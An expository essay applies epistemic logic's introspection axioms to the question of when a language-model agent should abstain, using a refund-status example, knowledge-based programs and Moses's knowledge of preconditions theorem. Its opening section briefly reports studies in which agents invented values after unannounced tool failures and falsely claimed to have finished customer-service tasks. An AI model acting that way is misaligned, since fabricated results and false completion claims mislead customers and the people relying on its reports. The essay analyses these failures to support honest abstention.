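# Introspection axioms and whether language-model agents know what they do not know

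## What knowledge, introspection and abstention mean here

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces its modern form to Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists and economists have since used it to reason about what a machine, or a player in a game, can conclude from its information. Two of its principles concern what an agent knows about its own knowledge. According to positive introspection, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. According to negative introspection, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. Anyone who instructs an AI system to admit ignorance relies on these principles, especially the second.

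A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. It becomes a language-model agent when its developers connect it to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The agent reads a message, calls a tool, reads the result, and then answers or takes another action.

Such an agent must abstain when it does not know. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 20 datasets that tests whether models hold back from unanswerable questions. It counts any response that refrains from answering directly as abstention, even one that answers part of the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the word more widely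 to include refusals of harmful requests. The requirement does not cover those refusals because they have nothing to do with ignorance.

A rule for what an agent should do when it doesn't know something works only if the agent can detect that it doesn't know. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported tool failures honestly when they were notified of them. The invented values came largely from agents that had to infer a failure because nothing in their input declared it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of customer-service tasks for cases where the agent claimed to have finished but the system's records contradicted it. These cases made up 44 to 52 per cent of all failures in domains where the agent alone controlled the system, and 3 per cent in a domain where a simulated user could also check the system's state. The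 domains may differ in other respects, so the gap is only suggestive.

### The refund example

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle customers' messages. The agent submitted a refund to a payment service, which replied "accepted". Some days later, the customer asks whether the refund has gone through. The agent has received nothing further.

In Coda's *Refund Status Codes*, the documentation of a real payment company, "accepted" means that a refund is still pending; only "succeeded" and "failed" are final. The web's protocol, HTTP, has a similar general reply, "202 Accepted". The standard published by the RFC Editor calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal" because the server may or may not go on to act on the request. Pending refunds do fail. *Refund and cancel payments*, from Stripe, another payment company, lists closed bank accounts and card problems as causes, and the bank can take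 up to 30 days to return the money.

The agent's evidence therefore fits two situations.

| Situation | Reply the agent has seen | What happened next | Has the refund gone through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | "accepted" | The bank completed the refund | Yes |
| w₂ | "accepted" | The bank rejected the refund | No |

Logicians call such alternatives possible worlds: each is a complete way things could be, as far as the facts under discussion go. Everything the agent has to go on at a moment is its local state. In the example this includes the shop's instructions, the conversation, the service's reply and whatever the model retains from training, and all of it is the same in w₁ and w₂. Situations in which the agent has the same local state are indistinguishable. (A refund that the bank is still processing would fit the evidence as well. It would add a second "no" to the table and change nothing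 in what follows.)

Now let p stand for "the refund has gone through" and write Kp for "the agent knows that p". The usual definition makes Kp true in a situation exactly when p is true in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from it. In symbols:

w ⊨ Kp if and only if w′ ⊨ p for every w′ such that wRw′.

Here w ⊨ p means that p is true in situation w. The accessibility relation R links each situation to those the agent cannot rule out when it is in that situation. In the example, R links each of w₁ and w₂ to itself and to the other.

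Suppose w₁ is the actual situation, so the money has arrived. The agent cannot rule out w₂, where p is false, so it does not know p (¬Kp). A plain "yes" would be true but unjustified. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) applies the same standard to broken tools, where a browser timeout does not justify the claim to have verified a page. The agent also does not know that the refund has failed, since it cannot rule out w₁ either. It therefore does not know whether p (¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p), and this is the condition for abstaining. ¬Kp alone is not enough, because it would also hold if the service had replied "failed", and the agent should then answer "no".

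Let r be "the service has accepted the request". The agent does know r, because r is true in both situations, so Kr holds. It can therefore tell the customer that the service has accepted the refund but that it cannot confirm completion. That reply asserts r and abstains on p. Wen and colleagues recommend treating abstention as a prompt to look for more information, and here the agent could query the service again. A reply of "succeeded" would eliminate w₂, provided that the status is final. At Stripe it is not always final, because for some payment methods a refund marked "succeeded" reverts to "requires_action" when the customer's bank sends the money back. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include that possibility, and whether the agent knows p depends on that decision.

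### The axioms and the systems S4, S5 and KD45

The operator K can apply to formulas that already contain it. In the example, Kr is true in both situations, so the agent knows that it knows r (KKr). Likewise, ¬Kp is true in both, so the agent knows that it does not know p (K¬Kp). Both results come from the arrows between w₁ and w₂. The axioms of epistemic logic generalise these results, and each axiom holds for every proposition exactly when the accessibility relation has a certain property.

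| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (truth) | What the agent knows is true | Kp → p | Reflexive: every situation has access to itself |
| 4 (positive introspection) | If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p | Kp → KKp | Transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu |
| 5 (negative introspection) | If the agent does not know p, it knows that it does not know p | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu |

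Axiom T holds because w is accessible from itself, so if p is true in every situation accessible from w, it is true in w. For axiom 4, suppose the agent knows p in w, and let v be any situation accessible from w. By transitivity, every situation accessible from v is also accessible from w, so p is true in all of them and the agent knows p in v. The agent therefore knows in w that it knows p. For axiom 5, suppose the agent does not know p in w. Then p is false in some situation u accessible from w. By the Euclidean condition, every situation accessible from w has access to u. The agent therefore does not know p in any situation it cannot rule out, so it knows in w that it does not know p.

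Logicians combine the axioms into systems. All the systems here also contain a distribution principle called axiom K: if the agent knows that p implies q, and knows p, then it knows q. S4 adds T and 4. S5 also adds 5, so what the agent knows is true and both introspection axioms hold. The relation in S5 is an equivalence relation, which sorts situations into groups. The agent can tell the groups apart but not the situations within a group. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so both introspection axioms hold under the indistinguishability reading of knowledge.

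To see the difference between S4 and S5, suppose the refund example loses its arrow from w₁ to w₂ but keeps the one from w₂ to w₁. The relation is still reflexive and transitive, so T and 4 hold. Axiom 5 fails at w₂ because the agent does not know p there but cannot rule out w₁, where it does know p. It therefore does not know that it does not know p.

Axiom 4 is redundant in S5. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) contains a short proof. Suppose Kp. If the agent knew that it did not know p, then by T it would not know p, which contradicts Kp; hence ¬K¬Kp. Axiom 5, applied to the proposition ¬Kp, turns this into K¬K¬Kp. The contrapositive of axiom 5 is ¬K¬Kp → Kp, and since this is a theorem, the agent knows it. The distribution principle then gives KKp. Truth and negative introspection therefore imply positive introspection, so an argument against axiom 4 is also an argument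 against S5. An argument against S5 need not count against axiom 4, since S4 includes axiom 4 but not axiom 5.

Beliefs can be false, so axiom T does not hold for belief. KD45, the usual logic of belief, replaces T with the weaker axiom D, Bp → ¬B¬p, where Bp means "the agent believes that p". Under D, the agent does not believe both a proposition and its negation. The corresponding condition is that the relation is serial, meaning that every situation has access to at least one situation. KD45 keeps axioms 4 and 5, now for B, but has to list 4 separately because the proof of 4 above used T.

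An agent that takes "accepted" to mean "completed" fits this system. In both w₁ and w₂, it considers only w₁ possible. It therefore believes p in both situations, and believes that it believes p, but p is false in w₂. Its answer there would be a confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives as if it knew the answer to be true.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, including Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, whose 1995 textbook is a standard one in computer science. Philosophers dispute both introspection axioms, the negative one more sharply.

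### Three reasons to abstain

An agent could be unable to tell a customer the outcome of a refund request for three reasons. The bank may not have decided yet, in which case nobody knows whether it will approve the refund. The customer may have two refunds outstanding and ask about "my refund", in which case nobody could answer without knowing which one the customer means. Or the bank may have already rejected the refund and recorded the decision, in which case others know the answer but the agent does not.

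Researchers who study language models have names for each case. Kirichenko and colleagues call questions without an agreed answer "answer unknown" and distinguish them from "underspecified" questions, which would be answerable with more detail. Their example is a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "model-specific unknown" only for things that people know but a given model fails to produce however one phrases the question. These often include questions about events after a model's training, which *AbstentionBench* calls "stale". The benchmark also includes questions with false premises and questions of personal opinion, which are not cases of missing facts. The labels do not match perfectly, since the survey puts ambiguous questions under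 "model-agnostic unknown", together with those that nobody can answer.

These cases need different remedies. Asking the customer settles which refund is meant, and another call to the payment service may return the bank's decision, but neither helps when no decision exists. The agent also has to detect different things. Any careful reader could see from the question that the dog's weight is missing. A model can learn from text that nobody knows the answer to a question, just as it learns other facts. It has to judge its own knowledge only when it lacks something that others have, so only those cases really test negative introspection. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models did well on questions with unknown answers and struggled in all the other scenarios. Those models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now well behind the best, but the uneven results are reason enough not to assume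 that a model that succeeds with one kind of question will succeed with another.

### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. Suppose an agent receives 100 questions. Somebody could answer 85 of them, and the other 15 either have no known answer or lack necessary information.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
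|---|---|---|---|
| 85 answerable questions | 72 | 5 | 8 |
| 15 unanswerable questions | – | 3 | 12 |

The agent answers 72 + 5 + 3 = 80 questions, so its coverage is 80 per cent. Of those answers, 72 are correct, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent can reach full coverage by never abstaining, or perfect accuracy by answering a single easy question.

The rate at which the agent abstained when it should have depends on which questions are counted as calling for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count the questions labelled unanswerable, which gives a score of 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent. The formula in Wen and colleagues also counts the five wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, which gives 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Those five questions had answers that the model did not know, so a score that omits them leaves out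 the failures that bear most directly on negative introspection. Neither score counts the eight abstentions on answerable questions as correct, although in some of them the agent may have correctly recognised a gap in its own knowledge.

Calibration is agreement between stated or computed confidence and the frequency of correct answers. If an agent attaches a confidence of 95 per cent to 40 of its 80 answers and 85 per cent to the other 40, and 38 of the first group and 34 of the second are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on this sample. If it had attached 99 per cent to all 80, it would have been overconfident by nine percentage points. An agent that attached 90 per cent to every answer, with the same 72 correct, would also be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help to find the eight errors.

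Calibration describes a batch of answers, whereas Kp concerns one proposition in one situation. An agent may be 95 per cent confident that "the refund has gone through" and be right about 95 of every 100 such refunds. It still cannot rule out w₂, so by the definition above it does not know p.

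## Writing the requirement and finding where each axiom is used

The shop wants its refund agent to abstain when it does not know, to answer when it does know, and not to volunteer claims that it does not know to be true. The instruction "abstain when you do not know" covers only the first of these, so a usable requirement needs three rules.

### The three rules

Let assert(p) be true at the moments when the agent states that p, abstain(p) when it declines to say whether p, and lookup(p) when it calls a tool to find out whether p. The agent does only one of these at a time. Let ask(p) be true from the moment the customer asks whether p, up to and including the moment when the agent answers or abstains. In temporal logic, □φ means that φ is true now and at every later moment, and ◇φ means that φ is true now or at some later moment.

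| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Never assert p without knowing p | □(assert(p) → Kp) |
| Abstention | When asked whether p without knowing the answer, abstain or look it up | □((ask(p) ∧ ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) → (abstain(p) ∨ lookup(p))) |
| Answering | When asked whether p and knowing p, answer | □((ask(p) ∧ Kp) → assert(p)) |

The assertion and answering rules apply to ¬p as well as to p, so they cover the answer "no". The abstention rule uses the same condition as the refund example, ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p.

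Only the answering rule excludes an agent that always abstains, since such an agent satisfies the abstention rule and, because it asserts nothing, the assertion rule. When the customer has asked about p, the assertion rule adds nothing to the other two. If the agent does not know the answer, it has to abstain or look it up, and if it knows that p is false, it has to assert ¬p, so the other two rules already prevent it from asserting p without knowing it. The assertion rule matters for statements nobody requested, such as "your refund has gone through" at the end of a message about delivery times.

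The rules also allow an agent to look things up forever. A developer can prevent this by adding □(ask(p) → ◇(assert(p) ∨ assert(¬p) ∨ abstain(p))), which requires the agent to eventually answer every question or abstain.

In *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, Halpern considers nearly the same requirement for a knowledge base, which should answer a query with "yes" if it knows the statement, "no" if it knows the negation, and "I don't know" otherwise. He uses the example to show that we can't always judge a requirement by inspecting one execution at a time. To see why, we need a model in which the agent's knowledge depends on the other executions that could have occurred.

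### Runs and local states

Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi developed such a model, and Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives a short account of it. A global state is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment. It consists of the agent's local state and the state of the environment, which here includes the bank's decision and any messages still in transit. A run assigns a global state to each moment, so it is one complete history. A system is the set of all runs that are possible, and a point (r, t) is the moment t in the run r. For a system S, the definition of knowledge becomes:

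S, r, t ⊨ Kφ if and only if S, r′, t′ ⊨ φ for every point (r′, t′) of S at which the agent has the same local state as at (r, t).

The situations w₁ and w₂ are now points on two different runs. Which runs belong to the system depends partly on the agent's protocol, a function that maps each local state to an action. It also depends on the setting, which consists of the possible starting conditions, the ways the bank and the payment service may behave, and the effect of each action. Changing any of these may change what the agent knows in the same local state.

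Moses's rule of thumb is that an agent's local state should contain the local information the agent may use when deciding what to do. A tool result that the software has deleted from the conversation to save space is therefore no longer part of the local state.

Both introspection axioms hold because having the same local state is an equivalence relation. If the agent has the same local state at x and y, the same points are indistinguishable from both, so Kp has the same truth value at x and y. If Kp is true at x, it is therefore true at every point indistinguishable from x, which is what KKp means (axiom 4). If Kp is false at x, it is false at all those points, so the agent knows that it does not know p (axiom 5).

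The proof does not assume that the agent can reflect. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this notion of knowledge external and information-based, and note that its properties depend on subtle assumptions about the system. Moses applies it to a lamp switch. In the "off" position, the switch knows that the lamp is not lit. In the "on" position, it knows that the lamp is lit, but only if no run of the system has a burnt-out bulb, a broken cord or a similar fault. The switch satisfies both axioms, although it cannot report its ignorance. Moses therefore says that the designer must get the necessary information to the agent and ensure that the agent detects that it has it. The proof guarantees only that the local state contains something to detect.

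### Programs that test for knowledge

A developer could try to turn the rules directly into what computer scientists call a knowledge-based program: if Kp then answer "yes", else if K¬p then answer "no", else abstain. Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, point out that such a program leaves open how the agent learns the fact. The same program would suit both a service that sends notifications and one that the agent has to query.

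Each test in the program must be a function of the agent's local state. If a test were true at one point and false at another where the agent had the same local state, the program would prescribe different actions and the agent could not tell which to take. "If the refund has gone through, say yes" fails for this reason, since p is true in w₁ and false in w₂. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) therefore requires every formula in an agent's program to be local to that agent.

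Moses defines a fact φ as local to the agent if φ → Kφ is true throughout the system, so that the agent knows φ whenever φ is true. This definition shows where the requirement uses each axiom:

- The answering rule takes effect when Kp is true. For Kp to be local, Kp → KKp must hold, and this is axiom 4.
- The abstention rule takes effect when ¬Kp is true (and ¬K¬p as well). For ¬Kp to be local, ¬Kp → K¬Kp must hold, and this is axiom 5. The same axiom applied to ¬p makes ¬K¬p local.

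Without axiom 5, the answering and abstention rules can conflict. In the variant of the refund example that satisfied S4 but not S5, the agent knows p in w₁ but not in w₂. If its local state is the same in both, the answering rule requires it to say "yes" in w₁ and the abstention rule forbids it to say "yes" in w₂, so no program can comply with both rules. A failure of axiom 4 produces the same kind of conflict. The agent would know p and so have to assert it, but it could not rule out a situation in which it did not know p and so was forbidden to assert it.

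Making abstention the default replaces a detector of ignorance with a detector of knowledge that must have no false positives. The program tests only for knowledge and abstains whenever the test fails. This works if the test is exact, but it does not avoid axiom 5, because the test's failure is then as much a feature of the local state as its success, which makes ¬Kp local. If the test sometimes succeeds when the agent does not know p, the agent asserts something it does not know.

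#### Why the program cannot simply run

Even with local tests, nobody can execute a knowledge-based program directly. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) explains why. Whether Kp is true depends on the set of all runs, the runs depend on what the agent does, and what the agent does depends on whether Kp is true. Researchers therefore treat the program as a specification. An ordinary program, whose tests refer only to stored data, implements the specification if each of its tests agrees with the corresponding knowledge test in the system that the ordinary program generates. For example, the test "the service has replied 'succeeded'" could replace Kp if "succeeded" is always final and the agent has no other way of learning that a refund went through.

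According to *Knowledge-based programs* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1997), a knowledge-based program may correspond to no system, one system or many. Halpern and Moses give an example that corresponds to no system. A sender has to transmit one bit over a line that always delivers after five rounds, and it should stop sending once it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit. If it sends the bit in the first round, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not have sent it. But if it never sends the bit, the bit never arrives, so it should have sent it. This program appeared in a draft of the 1995 textbook, and the authors took several months to notice the problem.

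A careless rule about lookups would have the same defect. Suppose the shop instructed its agent to query the payment service unless the agent knew it would eventually find out whether the refund had gone through. If a query always produces a final answer and the agent has no other way to find out, the rule requires it to query if and only if it never will query.

The three rules avoid this problem as long as p concerns what has already happened and the agent's local state includes the time. We can then construct the system forward from the first moment. The possible histories up to each moment determine what the agent knows about p, that knowledge determines which actions the rules permit, and those actions determine the possible histories up to the next moment. If the developer also specifies when the agent abstains and when it looks something up, exactly one system results.

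### What the agent must know when it acts

Moses proves that a rule about the world alone has the same effect as the rules considered so far, which mention knowledge. In his example, a cash machine may pay out only to customers with good credit. The machine loses its connection to the bank and refuses a customer whose credit is good. The specification does not mention what the machine knows, but the machine has to refuse, because if it paid customers whose credit it could not check, it would eventually pay one without good credit.

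His knowledge of preconditions theorem generalises the example. Call ψ a necessary condition for an action if ψ is true at every point of the system where the agent performs the action. Call an action conscious if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. The theorem is then:

If ψ is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then Kψ is also a necessary condition for that action.

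To prove it, suppose the agent performs the action at some point without knowing ψ. By the definition of K, ψ is false at another point with the same local state. Because the action is conscious, the agent performs it there too, so ψ was not a necessary condition.

A shop could leave knowledge out of the assertion rule and require only that the refund agent never tell a customer a refund has gone through when it has not. To comply in every possible run, the agent would still have to know p whenever it asserted p, so requiring only truth does not weaken the rule.

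The fact ψ can be about knowledge. The assertion rule makes Kp a necessary condition for asserting p, so by the theorem the agent must know that it knows p when it asserts p. The answering rule forbids the agent to abstain on an open question when it knows the answer. This makes ¬Kp a necessary condition for abstaining, so by the theorem the agent must know that it does not know p when it abstains. If the shop dropped the answering rule, abstaining would not have this condition, and an agent could abstain on everything without knowing what it does not know. Negative introspection is required only when the agent must abstain if it does not know and may not abstain if it does.

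This conclusion does not depend on how the rules define "know". Suppose the shop prefers another notion, K*, perhaps one based on how often the model answers correctly, and keeps K for what follows from the local state. If K*p is a necessary condition for asserting p, the theorem gives K(K*p), and if ¬K*p is a necessary condition for abstaining, it gives K(¬K*p). The agent's local state must therefore settle whether the agent knows p in the sense the rules use. If it doesn't, no amount of training will enable the agent to follow the rules.

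### Whether sampled output is a conscious action

The replies of most language models are not conscious actions under Moses's definition. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities, so an agent in the same local state may reply "yes" in one run and "I can't confirm that" in another. Moses says conscious actions typically come from deterministic protocols, provided that the agent can also act at every step. Software that always picks the most probable text would be deterministic as long as the computation gives the same result each time. The agent may still be unable to act at every step, for instance when a platform cuts it off before it has replied. Moses notes that the theorem in this form does not cover nondeterministic protocols or asynchronous systems, although variants of it do.

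For a question like the one about the refund, randomness matters little. Suppose the agent has some chance of saying "yes" in a local state that fits both w₁ and w₂. The bank made its decision before the draw, and the draw does not depend on that decision. So in some possible run, the bank rejected the refund and the draw produced "yes". If "yes" must never be false, the agent must have no chance of saying it in that local state.

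Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, proved this in general for finite systems in which every run has a positive probability, every agent knows the time, and the agent performs the action at most once per run. (Numbering the agent's replies meets this last condition.) If the truth of a fact at a given moment depends only on what has happened up to then, and the fact is certain to be true whenever the agent acts, the agent must assign it probability 1 when it acts. In these systems, probability 1 amounts to knowledge, because a single indistinguishable run in which the fact was false would lower the probability. The proof does not depend on how the agent makes its random choices, so it applies to a language model as well as to any other randomised program. Kp and ¬Kp also meet the condition on facts, since the local state before the draw determines both, so the conclusions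 about axioms 4 and 5 still hold when replies are sampled.

The theorem can fail for facts that depend on the agent's own choice. Zamir and Moses describe an agent that performs one of two actions, each with probability one half. "The agent is performing the first action" is true whenever it performs the first action, but beforehand the agent assigns it a probability of only one half. They mention similar failures when the action is sending a message and the fact concerns what the recipient does later. A refund agent that writes "I will check again tomorrow" is likewise making a claim about its own later behaviour. Even if the claim is true whenever the agent writes it, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent knows it is true.

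Sampling makes the rules very hard to satisfy literally. If the agent does not know p but would say "yes" in one draw out of 10,000, the run with that draw belongs to the system and violates the assertion rule. A realistic requirement has to tolerate some errors. This leads to probabilistic versions of the rules, which depend on what one takes "know" to mean.

### Why no ordering of tool calls is enough

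Developers usually check agents by reading logs, but no condition on the order of events, such as "never say yes before the service has returned 'succeeded'", can express the requirement. Two imaginary deployments of the refund agent show why. In both, the bank decides within a day, and the payment service sends a notice only if the bank rejects the refund. In deployment A the notice always arrives the same day, but in deployment B it may get lost. On the third day, a customer asks whether the refund has gone through.

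| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has seen | "accepted", then nothing for three days | "accepted", then nothing for three days |
| Runs that fit this record | The bank completed the refund | The bank completed the refund, or it rejected the refund and the notice got lost |
| Does the agent know p? | Yes | No |
| Reply that the rules call for | "Yes" | Abstain or look it up |

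Suppose the bank completes the refund and the agent replies "yes". This run is possible in both deployments, and every event in it is the same, including those the agent cannot see. The agent has followed the rules in A but broken the assertion rule in B. A condition on the order of events either permits the run or forbids it, so it is wrong about one of the deployments. A complete record of what the bank did would not help, because the refund went through in both.

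*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) studies what processes can learn from messages that do not arrive. If a process stays silent only when some condition is true, the receiver can infer from its silence that either the condition was true or the process has failed. The receiver learns that the condition was true only if it can rule out a failure. The processes in the paper also share a clock. A refund agent without access to the date could not tell the third day from the first hour, so it would not know p even in deployment A.

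Adding more tool calls to the condition does not solve the problem. Moses describes four agents in a row, each with a number, and the first must print the largest. Suppose each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received. The first agent then knows the answer after a single message from its neighbour. But if it cannot rule out a fifth agent, it does not know the answer even after it has seen all four numbers. Similarly, a refund agent that has searched one database and found nothing does not know that no refund exists if a refund could be recorded elsewhere.

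The formal version uses KLTL, which is linear temporal logic with the operator K added. Linear temporal logic on its own has operators such as □ and ◇, and the truth of its formulas depends on a single trace, the sequence of facts that are true at each step of a run. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, give the clause for knowledge. At step i of a trace π,

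π, i ⊨ Kφ if and only if π′, i ⊨ φ for every trace π′ of the system on which the agent has made the same observations as on π from step 0 to step i.

No ordering condition can express the phrase "every trace π′ of the system". A requirement that relates several traces is called a hyperproperty. In Finkbeiner and Siber's example, a job applicant applies to two hiring systems with the same traces, but only the first lets the applicant see afterwards what the recruiter wanted. After the same rejection, the applicant knows in the first system which application would have succeeded, but in the second knows only that a different one was needed.

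An ordering condition can still give the right results within one fixed deployment. For example, "Say yes only after 'succeeded'" works where that status is final and there is no other source of knowledge. Implementing the knowledge-based program means finding such a condition, and software can help with this for small systems. Finkbeiner and Siber show that an algorithm can check formulas of a logic that includes KLTL on any finite model, and *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* describes how to construct an implementation for a single agent if one exists. Both methods need a model of the payment service that includes its possible failures. They can determine which reply is correct for each record, but not whether a given language model produces that reply.

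The condition may also stop working when the deployment changes. For ordinary requirements, a developer can restrict the conditions of use without rechecking, because every remaining run was already possible. Halpern shows that this is not always true of requirements about knowledge. Suppose the shop stops using the payment methods for which a refund marked "succeeded" can revert. Fewer runs are possible, so the agent knows more. Its assertions remain justified, but it may abstain on questions it can now answer, which breaks the answering rule. If the shop adds such payment methods, the agent knows less, and a "yes" that was justified may now break the assertion rule.

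KLTL also assumes that the agent forgets nothing and always knows how many steps have passed, because its clause for K compares everything the agent has observed since the start. Many language-model agents do not meet this condition because their software shortens long conversations. Suppose the service returned "succeeded", which is a final status, and the software later deleted the reply. By the KLTL clause the agent still knows p, so it has to answer "yes". But its actual local state may be the same as in a run where the deleted reply was "failed" and it has to answer "no", and it cannot give different answers from the same local state. The developer can either require the software to keep every status reply or define K by the shortened conversation, in which case the agent should abstain or query the service again.

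## Checking the axioms against confident error, limited discrimination and unawareness

Both introspection axioms hold for any agent whose knowledge depends only on its local state. But philosophers and economists have found cases where the axioms seem to fail: an agent that is sure of something false, one that perceives things imprecisely, and one that has never thought of a possibility. If an axiom fails for an agent, the abstention rule may require something the agent cannot do.

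### Confident error

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model answers "Sydney" without any sign of doubt. Let p be "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and take the confident answer to show that the model believes p. In 1978 the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen showed that a few plausible assumptions about knowledge and belief make this case impossible. They are axiom 5, axiom D (beliefs are consistent), and the principles that knowledge implies belief (Kp → Bp) and that belief implies belief that one knows (Bp → BKp).

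| Formula | For the model that says "Sydney" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bp | It believes that Sydney is the capital | It answers with full confidence |
| ¬Kp | It does not know that Sydney is the capital | p is false, and by axiom T nobody knows a falsehood |
| BKp | It believes that it knows this | Belief implies belief that one knows |
| K¬Kp | It knows that it does not know this | Axiom 5 |
| B¬Kp | It believes that it does not know this | Knowledge implies belief, applied to ¬Kp |

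The model now believes both Kp and ¬Kp, which contradicts axiom D. The proof needs p to be false only to establish ¬Kp, so the same contradiction follows for any agent that believes p without knowing it, even if p is true. The assumptions therefore imply Bp → Kp. Since knowledge also implies belief, belief and knowledge are equivalent under these assumptions, and no belief is false.

Language models make confident errors often enough for researchers to measure the rate, so at least one of the four assumptions is false for these models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiebe van der Hoek proved in 1993 that giving up any one of the assumptions prevents belief from collapsing into knowledge.

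In *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, Halpern keeps axiom 5 but questions whether knowledge always implies belief. He points out that the usual arguments for that assumption concern non-modal statements, which contain neither K nor B, such as "Sydney is the capital", and that it is much less clear what would justify a belief such as "I do not know p". He therefore limits the assumption to non-modal statements. The derivation then fails at its last line, which applied the assumption to ¬Kp.

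To show that the remaining assumptions are compatible with false beliefs, he uses a model with two situations. In the city example, these are c, where Canberra is the capital, and s, where Sydney is. The agent's information leaves both open, but it treats s as certain. A statement counts as known if it is true in both situations and as believed if it is true in s. This leaves the question of how to evaluate Kp inside a belief:

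- If K still refers to both c and s, the agent believes p and also believes that it does not know p. Belief then no longer implies belief that one knows. Halpern says he has most sympathy with this version, for the practical reason that it makes situations easy to model.
- If K refers only to s once it is inside a belief, the agent believes that it knows p. Its information still leaves c open, so K¬Kp remains true while B¬Kp is false. This is the version in which knowledge implies belief only for non-modal statements.

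Halpern proves that the axioms for the second version are sound and complete, so S5 can coexist with confident error. But K¬Kp now means only that the local state contains enough information to show that the agent does not know p, as with Moses's lamp switch. The agent may still believe that it knows p. If it does, and its replies follow its beliefs, it will say "Sydney" and claim to know it.

In the first version, an agent could do better. It resembles a refund agent that treats "accepted" as "completed" when planning but recognises that this is an assumption, and so can still abstain when a customer asks for confirmation.

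Stalnaker (2016), in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, takes a different course and gives up axiom 5 for knowledge. He keeps the other assumptions in full and adds that agents know what they believe and what they do not believe. Belief then turns out to be definable from knowledge:

Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp.

If an agent believes p, it believes that it knows p. By consistency, it does not believe that it does not know p, so it does not know that it does not know p. Conversely, suppose the agent does not believe p. It knows that it does not believe p, and since knowledge implies belief, it can infer that it does not know p. So if it does not know that it does not know p, it must believe p.

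By this equivalence, axiom 5 fails for p exactly when the agent believes p without knowing it. The model that says "Sydney" is an example. If the model is unsure instead, it knows that it does not know. For an agent of this kind, the abstention rule can achieve at most "abstain when you believe neither answer".

The corresponding logic is S4.2, which adds ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p to S4. Under Stalnaker's definition of belief, this axiom means only that beliefs are consistent. Lenzen also proposed S4.2 for knowledge. Franz von Kutschera preferred the stronger S4.4, whose extra axiom, (p ∧ ¬K¬Kp) → Kp, makes every true belief knowledge under the same definition. S4.4 would be a poor choice for the shop, because an agent that took "accepted" to mean "completed" would satisfy the assertion rule whenever the bank happened to have paid.

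### Limited discrimination

The next argument does not involve false belief. In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson imagines a Mr Magoo who looks at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. Suppose it is 666 inches tall. Magoo cannot distinguish this by sight from 665 or 667 inches, but he can see that the tree is not 0 inches tall.

Let hᵢ be "the tree is i inches tall". If the tree were i + 1 inches tall, Magoo could not tell by looking that it was not i inches tall. So if he knows that it is not i inches tall, it is not i + 1 inches tall either. This is a margin-for-error principle: to know something, one has to be right in all very similar cases too. Magoo has thought about his eyesight and knows that the principle applies to him, which gives the key premise, for every i:

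K(K¬hᵢ → ¬hᵢ₊₁).

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Magoo sees that the tree is not 0 inches tall: K¬h₀.
2. By axiom 4, he knows that he knows this: KK¬h₀.
3. By the premise, he knows that if he knows this, the tree is not 1 inch tall: K(K¬h₀ → ¬h₁).
4. By the distribution principle, he knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall: K¬h₁.

We then repeat steps 2 to 4 with h₁ in place of h₀, and so on. After 666 rounds, we conclude that Magoo knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. By axiom T, the tree is then not 666 inches tall, which contradicts its actual height of 666 inches. Every round uses axiom 4, which Williamson rejects.

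In a simple model without axiom 4, each height has access to itself and to the heights one inch above and below. This relation is not transitive, since 666 has access to 665 and 665 to 664, but 666 does not have access to 664. When the tree is 666 inches tall, Magoo knows that it is not 664. He cannot rule out 665, however, and at 665 he would not know that it is not 664, so he does not know that he knows. Each further "knows that" requires the true height to be another inch from 664. Axiom 5 must fail too, because T holds in this model, and T and 5 together imply 4. When the tree is 665 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not 664, but he cannot rule out 666, where he would know, so he does not know that he does not know.

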